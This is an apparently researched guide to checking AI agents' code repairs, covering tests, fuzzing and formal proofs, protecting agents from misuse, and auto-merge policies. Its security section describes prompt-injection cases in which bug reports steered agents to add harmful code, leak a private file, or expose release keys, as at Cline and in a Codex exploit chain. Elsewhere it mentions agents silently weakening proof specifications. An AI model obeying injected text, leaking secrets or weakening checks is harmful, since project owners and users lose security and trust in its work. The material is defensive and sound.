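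The shop could require developers who start a repair agent to explain the bug's cause in their own words before asking a colleague for a review. This moves some of the work back to the person who saved time by using the agent. Developers at the company studied by Newman and colleagues favoured a similar rule. Among strategies outside AI tooling, they most often chose review by the author before submission as one of the two most helpful. These are opinions, and nobody has measured whether the rule reduces bugs.

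A team should limit how many pull requests its agents open as well as how much each person reviews. GitHub's guide describes a review that takes about ten minutes. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent six to ten hours a week on reviews, enough for 36 to 60 pull requests at that pace, and fewer if some are complicated. A team whose agents open 100 a week has to add reviewers, stop some of the agents, or accept that people will skim. It can start by pausing its repair agents whenever the number of unread pull requests reaches a set limit.

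Planted bugs give reviewers feedback that ordinary work rarely provides. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. In the experiment at Microsoft, some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the researchers began requiring at least one comment, although a required comment may not be about the bug.

A team can measure both errors by giving reviewers some pull requests with a planted bug that the agent's comments don't mention and others with a convincing but wrong comment. The team should tell its developers about the tests in advance, use the results to improve the process instead of ranking people, and make sure that no planted bug can be merged. A few tests give only a rough estimate. If reviewers find eight of 20 planted bugs, their estimated detection rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from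 22% to 61%.

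## Testing and proving instead of reading

Some checks run the code or analyse it mechanically, so their results don't depend on how carefully anyone reads it. Teams need these checks more as agents speed up the earlier steps. Anthropic's May 2026 guide, *Using LLMs to secure source code*, reports that many agents can now search for vulnerabilities in parallel, and that the bottleneck has moved to verifying, sorting and patching what they find. Large companies seem to have published little detail about how they test AI-written changes, but most of the checks predate AI agents.

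The table lists seven of them in the order a team would usually apply them.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that fails before the fix and passes after it | A fix that does nothing, a test that can't detect the bug | Every other case | Minutes of writing |
| Existing tests | Regressions in tested behaviour | Regressions in untested behaviour | Machine time |
| Static analysis | Known dangerous patterns, values of the wrong type | Wrong business rules | Time spent on false alarms |
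| Mutation testing | Gaps in the tests | Requirements that nobody turned into code | One test run per planted fault |
| Comparison of old and new behaviour | Changes nobody intended | Faults in both versions | Recorded inputs, a safe copy of the system |
| Fuzzing | Crashes on unexpected inputs | Wrong results, unless someone supplies a rule | A small test program, hours of machine time |
| Formal proof | Every violation of a stated rule | Whatever the rule leaves out | Writing the rule, much computing |

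The repair agent's special case for the online shop can go through all seven. It fixed the fee for an order of exactly $50 but not for one of exactly €45:

```python
FREE_FROM = {"USD": 5000, "EUR": 4500}

def shipping(total, currency):
    if total == 5000 and currency == "USD":
        return 0
    if total > FREE_FROM[currency]:
        return 0
    return 600
```

### The new test and the old ones

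The new test has to fail on the old code and pass on the patched code, and the developer should read the error message from the first run. A test that fails because it misspells a function's name will pass once somebody corrects the spelling, and neither result has anything to do with the bug. The special case passes all four of the shop's tests, for orders of $40, $50, $60 and €60. If a full run takes hours, a team can run the tests closest to the change after every edit and the rest before the merge. Some tests fail at random, for instance when a server is slow, and a repair agent may respond by changing correct code. The team should repeat a failed test on the unchanged code before giving the agent the error message.

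### When a static analyser is wrong

Static analysers, which include security scanners, usually finish in seconds or minutes. They have no rule about shipping fees, so they don't flag the special case. At most, a style checker might flag the bare number 5000.

Because analysers raise many false alarms, some teams have an AI model read the output along with the code. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when that output is wrong. They built a simple analyser for C and C++ and gave models pairs of functions, one with a real vulnerability and one with the developers' repair. For some functions, they falsified the analyser's notes by reporting a check that didn't exist or reporting that an existing check was missing. One false note cited line 12 as the check on a value, but that line only returned an error code.

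False reassurances led some models to miss more vulnerabilities. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false reassurances about the same operations. Four of seven other models did significantly worse with false reassurances, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and sometimes raised it because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. DeepSeek's model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false reassurances.

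In the study of false accusations, agents often undid correct work, but they had no access to the facts that would have settled the accusation. Here the evidence was in the function itself, which may explain why the results seem to conflict.

When Liu and Gao asked DeepSeek's model to check each note against the code in a separate call, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances. On new functions, showing the model which notes the code contradicted raised detection from 54% to 66%. The gain for a second model, Qwen Plus, was half as large and could be due to chance. Instructions to distrust the notes didn't reliably help. The separate check also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so a team should use it to test an analyser's reassurances but not to dismiss its warnings.

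All the models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, and the researchers invented the false notes, so a commercial analyser's mistakes could have a larger or smaller effect on other agents. Showing the models every true note raised accuracy by only about two points, so a team that can't verify an analyser's guarantees loses little by withholding them from its review agent.

### Planting faults to test the tests

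Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool plants one small fault at a time, such as a changed number or comparison, and runs the tests after each. If they all pass, they can't detect that fault. The shop's four tests would give these results for the agent's patch:

| Planted fault | Test that fails |
|---|---|
| 5001 instead of 5000 in the special case | $50 |
| 0 instead of 600 in the last line | $40 |
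| Free shipping in euros from €55 | none |
| `>=` instead of `>` in the second condition | none |
| `>=` instead of `==` in the special case | none |

The fourth "fault" is the correct fix for the original bug, but both it and the agent's version pass every test. Someone now has to decide how much shipping to charge on a €45 order. When the developer adds a test that requires free shipping for that order, the agent's patch fails for the first time.

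The planted change in the last row has no effect, because dollar orders above the limit already ship free, so no test could ever detect it. Sorting out such cases takes time, and so does the testing, because each fault needs its own run. With a two-minute test suite, 500 faults take almost 17 hours on one machine, while the ten or so that fit into a small diff take about 20 minutes. Most teams would do well to start with the changed lines.

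A tool that tests the tests by planting faults in existing code can't alter code that nobody wrote. If the shop's developers forgot to exclude heavy furniture from free shipping, the code has no condition for the tool to change. An analysis of ten Java libraries, cited in *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that the tests never checked a substantial share of the documented behaviour. Most of these gaps were in functions whose lines the tests did run, and often in functions where the tests caught most of the planted faults.

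### Comparing old and new behaviour

A team can also run the old and new versions on the same inputs and list every difference. The shipping function has only 200,000 possible orders, so the team can try them all. The special case changes the fee for only one order, at $50, while the correct patch changes it for two, at $50 and €45. If the agent claims in its description that orders at the limit now ship free, but the list shows only one difference, the patch has missed a case.

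The comparison is most useful for finding unintended changes. If the shop replays last month's refunds with the correct patch, refunds for $50 orders come out $6 lower than before, which exposes the regression on the refund page.

Replaying real work requires recorded inputs and a copy of the shop that can't charge cards or send e-mails. Random numbers and temporary file names cause meaningless differences in the output. When Chen and colleagues ran the same programs in two environments, 43 of 3,241 outputs differed, all of them in four tasks whose output varies from run to run.

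Upgrades suit this method especially well, because a program should usually behave the same afterwards. A program uses other software through an API, the set of functions that software offers, and a new version can change a function's result without causing an error. For example, in newer versions of Python, the built-in function that adds numbers gives a slightly more accurate total, which may no longer match the totals in a company's stored accounts.

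In a November 2026 study, Chen and colleagues examined program repairs made after 60 documented changes to Python, SQLite (a database) and Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs). In the main experiments, an AI model assembled each repair from a menu of code fragments. An automatic check ran the repaired program on a few inputs and released it if the results met the requirement. The researchers then tested the released programs on hidden inputs to find the ones that were wrong.

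Testing with typical inputs let through 41% of all the wrong programs that the menu allowed. Adding one input, which the researchers had written from the release notes to exercise the documented change, reduced this to 6.5%.

### Who should write the tests

The models did worse when they chose the extra inputs themselves. The table shows the number of wrong repairs released in 456 attempts for each model and condition.

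| Repairing model | Typical inputs only | With the model's own tests | With one input from the release notes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 80 | 24 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71 | 47 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 49 | 30 | 7 | 8 |

The models' own tests reduced the number of wrong repairs released in every case, but no reduction was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Luna is a low-cost model and the other three are small open ones, so a current flagship model would probably release fewer wrong repairs.

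The results were weak partly because the smaller models wrote few usable tests. Qwen3-8B wrote at least one for only 30 of the 73 tasks. Chen and colleagues also suspected that a model that misreads the release notes writes tests that fit its misreading, but their data don't show that another model's tests catch more errors. On the 21 tasks for which every model had written tests, 16.1% of wrong first attempts passed tests by the same model, and 18.7% passed tests by a different one. Luna's tests were generally the best, whichever model had made the repair. Using a strong test writer therefore seems to matter more than using a different model, although the researchers did this analysis afterwards and on few cases.

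A repair agent still shouldn't write all the tests, because its patch and tests can then share the same misunderstanding of what the code should do, as in the nine faulty tests that Cai and colleagues found. A developer can guard against this by writing at least one test from the bug report before the repair starts and preventing the agent from editing that test. The agent can then add its own tests.

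A capable model can write that first test if it doesn't see the repair. In a separate session, the researchers gave Luna the requirement, the release notes and a typical input, but not the program. With up to three inputs from Luna, the check let through 7% of the wrong programs, almost as few as with the researchers' input. Using both caught more errors. Of 297 wrong programs that gave the right results on typical inputs, 31 passed with the researchers' input and 24 with Luna's, but only ten passed with both. Some of those ten had a limit that was slightly off, so a team should also test values just above and below each limit.

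The expected results in a test need more care than the inputs. In a further experiment, models wrote whole programs along with tests and expected results. The expected results were often wrong, and would have made the tests reject 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs, 49% of Qwen3.6's and 13% of Luna's. After an upgrade, the old program can be used to generate the expected results. In a bug fix, the old program gives the wrong result for at least one input, so the right one has to come from the requirement.

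Though its sample is small, the same experiment suggests that a better model's remaining mistakes can be harder to catch, which is a reason to keep testing its work. Luna made the fewest mistakes, with 23 wrong programs among the 199 that ran without errors on a typical input. But about 48% of those wrong programs passed even the test from the release notes, compared with about 11% for each of the other two models.

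### Fuzzing

A fuzzer can vary a known attack, but it can also search for crashes that nobody has reported. If it tested the shipping function, it would soon try a currency for which the shop has no limit, such as pounds, and the function would crash.

Charging €6 instead of nothing doesn't crash the program, so the fuzzer needs a rule to detect the error. A plausible rule such as "shipping never costs more for a larger order than for a smaller one in the same currency" misses this fault, because the special case obeys it. The rule "an order exactly at the limit ships free" exposes the fault if the fuzzer tries €45. Random totals would rarely hit that amount, but some fuzzers also try numbers that appear in the code, which include 4500.

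Developers have to write a small test program that feeds the generated data to the code. The fuzzer can then run for months, but it never finishes, because a month without crashes shows only that the inputs tried so far caused none. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source projects this way. While trying to prove that the code had no bugs, Claude later found hundreds that this fuzzing had missed, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

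### Formal proof

A formal proof covers all inputs at once. Someone writes the rule in a precise language, which makes it a specification, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step of the argument. For the shop, the specification could be:

for every currency *c* and every total *t*, shipping(*t*, *c*) = 0 if *t* ≥ FREE_FROM[*c*], and 600 otherwise

With the correct patch, the proof has two cases. If *t* is at least the limit, the condition holds and the function returns 0. If *t* is below the limit, the function returns 600. With the special case, the proof fails when *t* = 4500 and the currency is euros, because 4500 is not greater than 4500, so the function returns 600 instead of 0.

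Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing machine-checked proofs suits language models unusually well. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People can trust the result without reading the proof, as long as they trust the checker, which is a small program.

Such proofs used to take too much work for nearly everyone. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from the blockchain company Category Labs, describes a smaller proof. In July 2025, the company's staff spent four person-weeks proving by hand that every accepted transaction can pay its fees. The company now thinks agents could do more than 95% of that proof.

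The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a project with the company Theorem. In October, the two companies announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They automatically turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, each of which requires its test program to finish normally on every possible input up to a certain size. Claude then wrote the proofs, in some cases after repairing bugs. According to OpenNET, the proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

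The guarantee covers only 239 test programs and inputs under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and it rules out only crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. A program that uses a library in a way no test program does may still crash. The test programs do only one thing at a time, so the proofs don't cover errors that arise when several parts of a program run at once.

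A library can also give wrong answers without crashing. The special case would pass a proof of this kind, because charging €6 by mistake is not a memory error. Someone has to specify the right answers before a proof can rule out wrong ones. Claude proved a stronger result for the Linux kernel's zlib compression code by showing that it follows the published standard for its format, but few business rules have a standard that precise.

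The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, and an error in that model could make a proof worthless. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program for x86. This proof, like Anthropic's, is about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust that the compiler translated the source code correctly.

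Other projects prove something about a simplified copy of the code instead. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. He had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite a software toolkit in the proof language Lean, which led to 16 pull requests fixing real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, consider this an excellent way to find bugs. They also point out that it doesn't prove the toolkit is correct, because the Lean version may differ from the real code.

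An agent can also prove the wrong statement. If it quietly weakens the shop's rule to cover only dollars, the special case satisfies the rule and the checker accepts the proof. In *Updates*, GasStationManager (2026) recommends keeping the statements in a separate folder and using a tool to confirm that each proof establishes exactly what its statement requires. People then have to read only the statements, which are much shorter than the proofs.

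### When AI writes the specification

Teams will be tempted to let a model write the specification too, but a specification can run without errors and still describe the wrong problem. This happened with many of the specifications in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, October 2026), which tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Gemma 4 31B on logic puzzles, scheduling problems and planning tasks. Each model translated problems from ordinary language into formal specifications for a solver, a program that works out the answer.

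The researchers compared two ways of repairing the model's specifications. In one, the model looked for mistakes in its own specification and rewrote it. In the other, a conventional program ran fixed checks and reported specific faults to the model. It might check whether the specification contained as many objects as the problem text mentioned, or whether the goal was reachable.

| Source of the diagnosis | Correct specifications | Broken by the repair | Share |
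|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 8,559 | 1,006 | 11.8% |
| Fixed checks | 8,528 | 110 | 1.3% |

When the model diagnosed the specifications itself, it broke more than it repaired. In the logic problems, the two Claude models reported faults in 90.6% of the correct specifications. The fixed checks also flagged 42.6% of these, but the system kept a rewrite only if a second run of the checks found fewer faults than the first. For the correct specifications, this rule blocked 94.6% of the rewrites that would have made the answer wrong.

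Better diagnosis mattered more than the rule for accepting rewrites. With the same rule in both systems, fixed checks gave 7.1 percentage points more correct answers on average than the model's own diagnosis. Adding the rule to self-diagnosis raised the share of correct answers by only 1.1 points. A team can apply both ideas to ordinary code by giving its repair agent a failing test instead of another model's opinion, and by discarding any edit that doesn't reduce the number of failures.

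Fixed checks can miss a requirement that the specification leaves out, as Vaccarino and colleagues acknowledge, because the incomplete specification can still run perfectly. If the shop's specification mentions only dollars, a proof will confirm that dollar orders are right, but somebody who knows the shop has to notice that it also sells in euros.

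## Protecting the review and repair agents from misuse

An agent that reviews and repairs code well can still harm a project if an outsider gains influence over it. The agent reads bug reports, comments and code written by strangers. It may also have access to private code, to the secrets (passwords and keys) that programs use to log in to other services, or to the process that releases new versions. An attacker who can steer the agent can use that access without having to break in.

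### Text that an AI takes for instructions

Prompt injection is text that an AI treats as instructions, although its operator meant it only as material to work on. For example, a complaint to the online shop could contain hidden instructions for the shop's repair agent. The SQL injection in the shop's order search had a similar cause, but placeholders prevent that by keeping user input separate from the SQL command. A language model reads its operator's instructions and the complaint together, and nothing separates the two as reliably.

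Microsoft (2026) found injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several companies. Some included instructions that a person viewing the web page would not see. In one repository, which Microsoft believes an attacker was using for practice, a fake feature request got an agent to add harmful code to a documentation page. If someone had merged the change, the page could have stolen visitors' login details. A crafted change can also mislead a review agent's judgment. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk, among others, on live workflows from four AI providers.

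The safest approach is to limit the damage that a misled agent can do, because telling it to ignore such instructions isn't enough. Microsoft recommends telling it this only as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues reviewed 274 papers and found no single type of defence that was robust in every important respect. Stronger protection also made agents slower and more expensive to run. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the company's system for running agents in automated jobs, starts from the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't.

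### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Microsoft's guide recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an automated job that uses AI may have at most two of three capabilities: reading untrusted text, accessing secrets or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating with the outside. The table applies the rule to four possible jobs at the shop.

| Job | Reads strangers' text | Reaches secrets or private data | Changes or sends something |
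|---|---|---|---|
| Labels customers' bug reports | yes | no | yes |
| Compares complaints with order records and shows staff the result | yes | yes | no |
| Repairs bugs that developers describe | no | yes | yes |
| Repairs bugs directly from customers' complaints | yes | yes | yes |

The last job breaks the rule. The shop could split it by having a developer read the complaint and describe the bug before the repair agent starts. But if the developer just pastes in the complaint, the stranger's text still reaches the agent.

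An agent that obeys the rule can still cause trouble. GitHub points out that an agent without access to any secrets could flood a project with pointless pull requests. Teams can also find it hard to tell which capabilities a job really has, as the coding-tool company Cline discovered.

### Three cases

In January 2025, researchers at Kudelski Security told CodeRabbit that RuboCop, a tool it used to check Ruby code, was running outside its intended isolated environment. An attacker could have exploited this flaw to run code on CodeRabbit's systems by submitting a pull request. According to Kudelski Security, the attacker could then have accessed one million repositories, with permission to change them. BeyondMachines reported that the attacker could also have obtained secrets, including database passwords and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app.

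CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) reports that the company disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the affected secrets within three hours, and moved RuboCop into the isolated environment within 12. It also added automatic checks that stop any service from running outside that environment. Its investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' data. The weak point was RuboCop, an ordinary program that the review service used, so a better language model would not have helped.

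Cline's case did involve prompt injection. Cline makes a coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. In December 2025, the company set up an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start this agent by filing a report, and that the agent could run commands. Its GitHub permissions only let it read the repository and edit bug reports. But the job that ran it shared stored files with the nightly release job, which had the keys for publishing new versions. Someone who controlled the first job could use those files to take over the second.

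The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, but Cline did nothing about it until he made it public on February 9. The team then removed the agent within 30 minutes and started replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong npm key, so the exposed one stayed active. On February 17, someone used that key to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent.

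That version was downloaded about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The title may overstate the number of machines, since one machine can download a package more than once. The harm was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the package was unchanged, but whoever had the key could have published something much worse.

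Cline compared its arrangement to "giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning that anyone could run commands. It has decided to make any future automation of this kind read-only and unable to run commands. Its release jobs no longer use shared stored files or permanent npm keys, and staff now test whether deleted keys have stopped working.

The third case, from November 2026, was a demonstration. OpenAI used its Codex agent to label new bug reports about Codex, and anyone could start the agent by filing one. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a route from such a report to the official Codex package, which has millions of downloads a month. Worty and Madder write that they gained control over the package's publishing process. They work for Depi, which sells protection against this kind of attack.

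Antipov (2026) is more cautious in the Russian news report *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*. The researchers ran commands and extracted credentials in their own test environment, which had looser settings than OpenAI's public configuration. Nobody has fully shown that the whole attack route would have worked on the original setup, and there is no sign of an infected release. The agent's task, choosing a label, did not require tools for running commands, and OpenAI replaced the agent with a call to a model that has none.

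### Setting up an agent that outsiders can reach

The following seven measures assume that someone will eventually mislead the agent. Each makes the agent somewhat less convenient to use.

1. Give the agent read-only access by default. It can then study the code and propose a fix, but can't change the main code or publish anything. In GitHub's system, a separate job with limited permissions applies the proposals after automatic checks, and a team can cap the number of pull requests per run. Reading can still cause a leak. In July 2026, Levi, in *GitLost*, demonstrated that a stranger's bug report could get an agent to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. The agent had permission both to read the file and to post comments. A team should therefore limit an agent to the repository it works on. The cost is extra set-up, and a fix that involves two repositories will need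 a person or a special permission.

2. Keep secrets out of every job that outsiders can start. A misled agent then has no passwords to reveal. The rule has to cover indirect routes like the one at Cline. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a change that stops many such jobs from writing to files shared with more trusted ones. Some jobs now run without saving files for next time, which can make later runs slower. Teams can also restrict who starts a job, using a list of permitted people and events like the one in GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*. This protects the budget too, because 1,000 junk pull requests reviewed at $7.90 each, the median price of GitHub's most thorough setting, would cost $7,900. In return, outside contributors wait longer for a review, and tests that need a real key, such as one for the payment service, can't run on their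 changes until someone approves them.

3. Run the agent in an isolated environment, preferably a temporary machine that can reach only a short list of websites. This makes it much harder for a misled agent to get into other systems or send code to an attacker. Every tool has to be inside. Anthropic's Claude Code action for GitHub hid its secrets from the commands the agent ran, but the agent's file-reading tool could still reach them. Microsoft reported the gap on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic closed it on May 5. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* also recommends running the agent as the last step of a job, so that later steps don't inherit anything it changed. Isolation can make reviews worse. In CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 found one bug by trying the new code on archived web pages, which a strict list of websites would have blocked. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, and may be tempted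 to switch the restriction off. GitHub warns that doing so makes leaks more likely.

4. Use separate identities for the author and the approver. If the repair agent and the review agent share an account, an attacker who controls that account may be able to submit a change and approve it. GitHub's own coding agent can't approve or merge its pull requests, and the developer who requested a pull request can't approve it either. GitHub also lists the agent as the author of each change and that developer as co-author, so the team can see who started the work. The rule costs a second person's time for every change, which is a problem for a developer who works alone.

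5. Require human approval for changes to build and release files. These files determine which commands the automated jobs run and which secrets they receive, so one edited line could undo the first three measures. The files that contain an agent's own instructions need the same protection, since Isbarov and colleagues found two attacks through configuration files that worked on three different platforms. The approval should come before any job runs the new code. GitHub warns that without it, unreviewed code written by its agent could gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Releases can have a separate approval. GitHub (2026) describes an option, added to npm in May, that holds each new version until a maintainer confirms it with a second proof of identity. With that option in force, the key stolen from Cline would not have been enough to publish a version. The drawback is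 that even an urgent fix has to wait until a maintainer is available. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit that publishes security advice, recommends naming in advance the people who may approve a release.

6. Keep logs where the agent can't edit them. They should show who started each run, what the agent read, which commands it ran and which websites it contacted. Logs don't stop an attack, but they help a team find out how far it got. Cline was able to check every version published during the eight weeks of exposure against its source code or its records of authorised runs, and found no other unauthorised release. Logs take up storage and may contain customers' data, so they need protection as well. Someone also has to look at them, or set up alerts for unusual events, such as an agent contacting a new website.

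7. Prepare a way to stop the agent, and practise using it. At least two people should know how to switch off its jobs, cancel its keys and hold back releases. After cancelling a key, they should try to use it. Cline relied on a management page that showed no active keys, although the exposed one still worked. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each job, so that cancelling one doesn't stop everything else, though this leaves more keys to manage. The team also needs an address for security reports that someone reads every day, because an emergency stop is useless if a warning goes unanswered for 39 days. While the agent is off, its reviews and repairs go back to people, so the team has to keep enough of them who know the code.

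## Deciding which changes may merge without a person

An agent will miss bugs even if no outsider can manipulate it, so a team has to decide which changes the agent may merge without human review. A new login check is much riskier than a corrected typo, and the companies that have published their rules skip human review only for some changes.

### Five levels of authority

| Level | What the agent may do | What its mistakes lead to |
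|---|---|---|
| Comment | Post findings that people may ignore | Wasted reading |
| Block | Stop a merge until someone resolves its finding | Good changes wait |
| Propose fixes | Open pull requests that a person reviews and merges | Reviewers spend time on wrong fixes |
| Merge low-risk changes | Approve and merge changes of listed kinds | Bugs enter the main code, but only through those kinds of change |
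| Merge anything | Approve and merge every change | Any missed bug enters the main code |

An agent that blocks changes needs high precision, because each false alarm holds up a good change until someone overrules it. High recall is necessary when an agent merges changes on its own, because no person will catch the errors it misses.

According to Anthropic's documentation, its review agent's check always ends with a neutral result, so it never blocks a merge. A team that wants blocking can write a script that reads the number of severe findings and stops the merge. People still approve the changes. GitHub went further in September. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, off by default, that lets GitHub's review agent give an approval that counts towards the number a project requires. Administrators can limit the option to certain file paths, and any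 new edit cancels the approval.

Some companies let an agent approve a change but require a person to merge it. This makes it easy to tell afterwards who released the change, but that person can merge it without reading the code.

*Soei* (2026) proposes a similar ladder for coding agents. An agent earns each level separately for each kind of task, and loses it automatically if later tests or live use give worse results. In practice, agents have rarely had the power to approve. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (May 2026) found that an agent was recorded as the approver of only 0.24% of merged agent pull requests, or 54 in total. In many of those, a person had already accepted the change and a program only carried out the merge.

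### What a mistake would cost

A team can sort its changes by how much harm a mistake could do, how easily someone could undo it, and how well automatic checks cover the change. The table compares four changes at the online shop on these three points.

| Change | Cost of a mistake | Undoing it | Automatic checks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling on a help page | A confused reader | Minutes | Few, but there is little to check | Agent merges |
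| New column in the staff's stock report | Staff order the wrong quantity | Minutes for the code, days for the order | Tests against known totals | Agent merges and notifies staff |
| Payment calculation | Thousands of wrong charges | Minutes for the code, weeks for refunds | Strong, if the rule itself is right | One person approves |
| Login code | Strangers open customers' accounts | Impossible once data has leaked | Weak against attackers | Two people approve |

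A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. The shop can test its shipping function on every possible order, but if someone misunderstood the rule, the wrong prices will still pass the tests. A change's category alone isn't enough to decide whether it may merge without a person, either. Changing "30 days" to "60 days" on the returns page is a documentation edit, but it also changes what the shop promises every customer.

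The number of lines is a poor guide to the harm a change can do. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes the rules at Rewind, a company that backs up other companies' data. It compares a 12-line change that adds an index to a table of 50 million rows, which can lock the table and take the service down, with 3,000 lines of program-generated code that carry almost no risk. Other companies do set size limits. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) lists six conditions for approval by an agent at Ona, which sells coding agents, and the first is fewer than 1,000 changed lines. A size limit is still useful because review agents find fewer bugs in large diffs. The other conditions limit the damage if the agent misses a bug.

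Teams also have to decide who or what classifies each change. Ona doesn't let authors classify their own changes, since they would be tempted to call them low-risk. *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes a policy at the software consultancy Atomic Object that lets authors decide whether a change to a program's logic needs a human reviewer. The policy always requires one for changes to the data model or to an API, because those are the hardest to reverse.

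Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a third method, in which a language model labels each pull request high or low risk. The web-hosting company tuned the model to be cautious, and it labelled 92% of security changes and 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high risk. Because the model mislabelled the rest, Vercel added fixed rules that it can't override. A person must always review changes to certain file paths and any pull request with 100 or more changed files. Rewind keeps a similar list for each repository, which an AI model drafted and people then checked.

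A rough calculation helps place the line between the tiers. If ten of every 100 changes contain a bug, a person who reads all 100 would catch about one that Claude Opus 5 missed, based on its CRBugBench results. If each reading takes ten minutes and costs the company $15, preventing that bug costs about $1,500. Mistakes in the payment calculation can easily cost more than that, though typos almost never do. If only one change in 100 contains a bug, the cost rises to about $15,000 per bug prevented. The calculation leaves out whatever the reader learns about the code, and the reading would be more valuable if the agent did worse on private code.

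### What companies let through

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example, a system called RADAR that has merged more than 331,000 changes. For changes written by AI, RADAR first excludes open-source code and code that falls under SOX, the US law on financial reporting. A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Finally, a review agent must rate its confidence that every part of the change is safe at eight out of ten or higher. If the change passes, RADAR merges it after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

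Meta gives its coding agent sets of instructions, such as those for removing unused code, and decides separately for each set whether the resulting changes may merge without a person. Each set needs a 60-day record with no incidents, few rejections by people and few merges that someone later undid. Meta also limits the number of merges per day. Changes made under a set with a strong record qualify if they are in the less risky half of Meta's code changes, while changes made under other sets must be in the safest fifth.

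RADAR's changes led to incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and to reverts at one third the rate. Much of that difference comes from picking safe changes. In the paper's example, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest, whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random.

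Smaller companies set different rules for which changes may merge without a person. *AI is approving our pull requests* describes the practice at Intercom, which makes customer service software.

| Company | Share without a human reviewer | Who merges | Always needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 58% in its largest repository | Agent | Login, payments, security, infrastructure |
| Rewind | About 40% in the first two weeks | Engineer, or GitHub automatically; always a person if an agent wrote the code | Login, permissions, encryption, the approval rules themselves |
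| Intercom | Over 19% | Automatic for at least some changes | Large changes |
| Ona | Not published | Always a person | Login, database migrations, infrastructure |

Vercel has the most useful safety data. Nobody reverted any of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, compared with two of the 513 that a person reviewed. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that review makes no difference, because even at the reviewed changes' revert rate of about 0.39%, there would be a 7% chance of seeing no reverts among 671. Authors also chose which changes to send for review, and may have picked the trickier ones. Only one rollback in the experiment followed an incident, and it involved a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

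Intercom reports that developers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare who wrote the code, not who reviewed it, and the AI may have had easier work. The revert rates also leave out bugs that someone fixed with a new edit. Ona has published figures only on speed, with the median wait for a first approval falling from almost three hours to under four minutes.

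Companies also disagree about what is low-risk. Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* normally requires a second person to review changes, but allows an AI review alone for listed changes, including simple fixes to release processes and configuration. At Ona, a person reviews any change to infrastructure or to the configuration of automated jobs. Ona's rule is safer if an attacker might reach the agent.

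Some open-source projects ban autonomous agents entirely. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that such bans made up 13.8% of 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions. The code editor Zed and Bitcoin's main software project both have one. These projects receive work from strangers they can't hold responsible, a problem companies don't have with their own staff.

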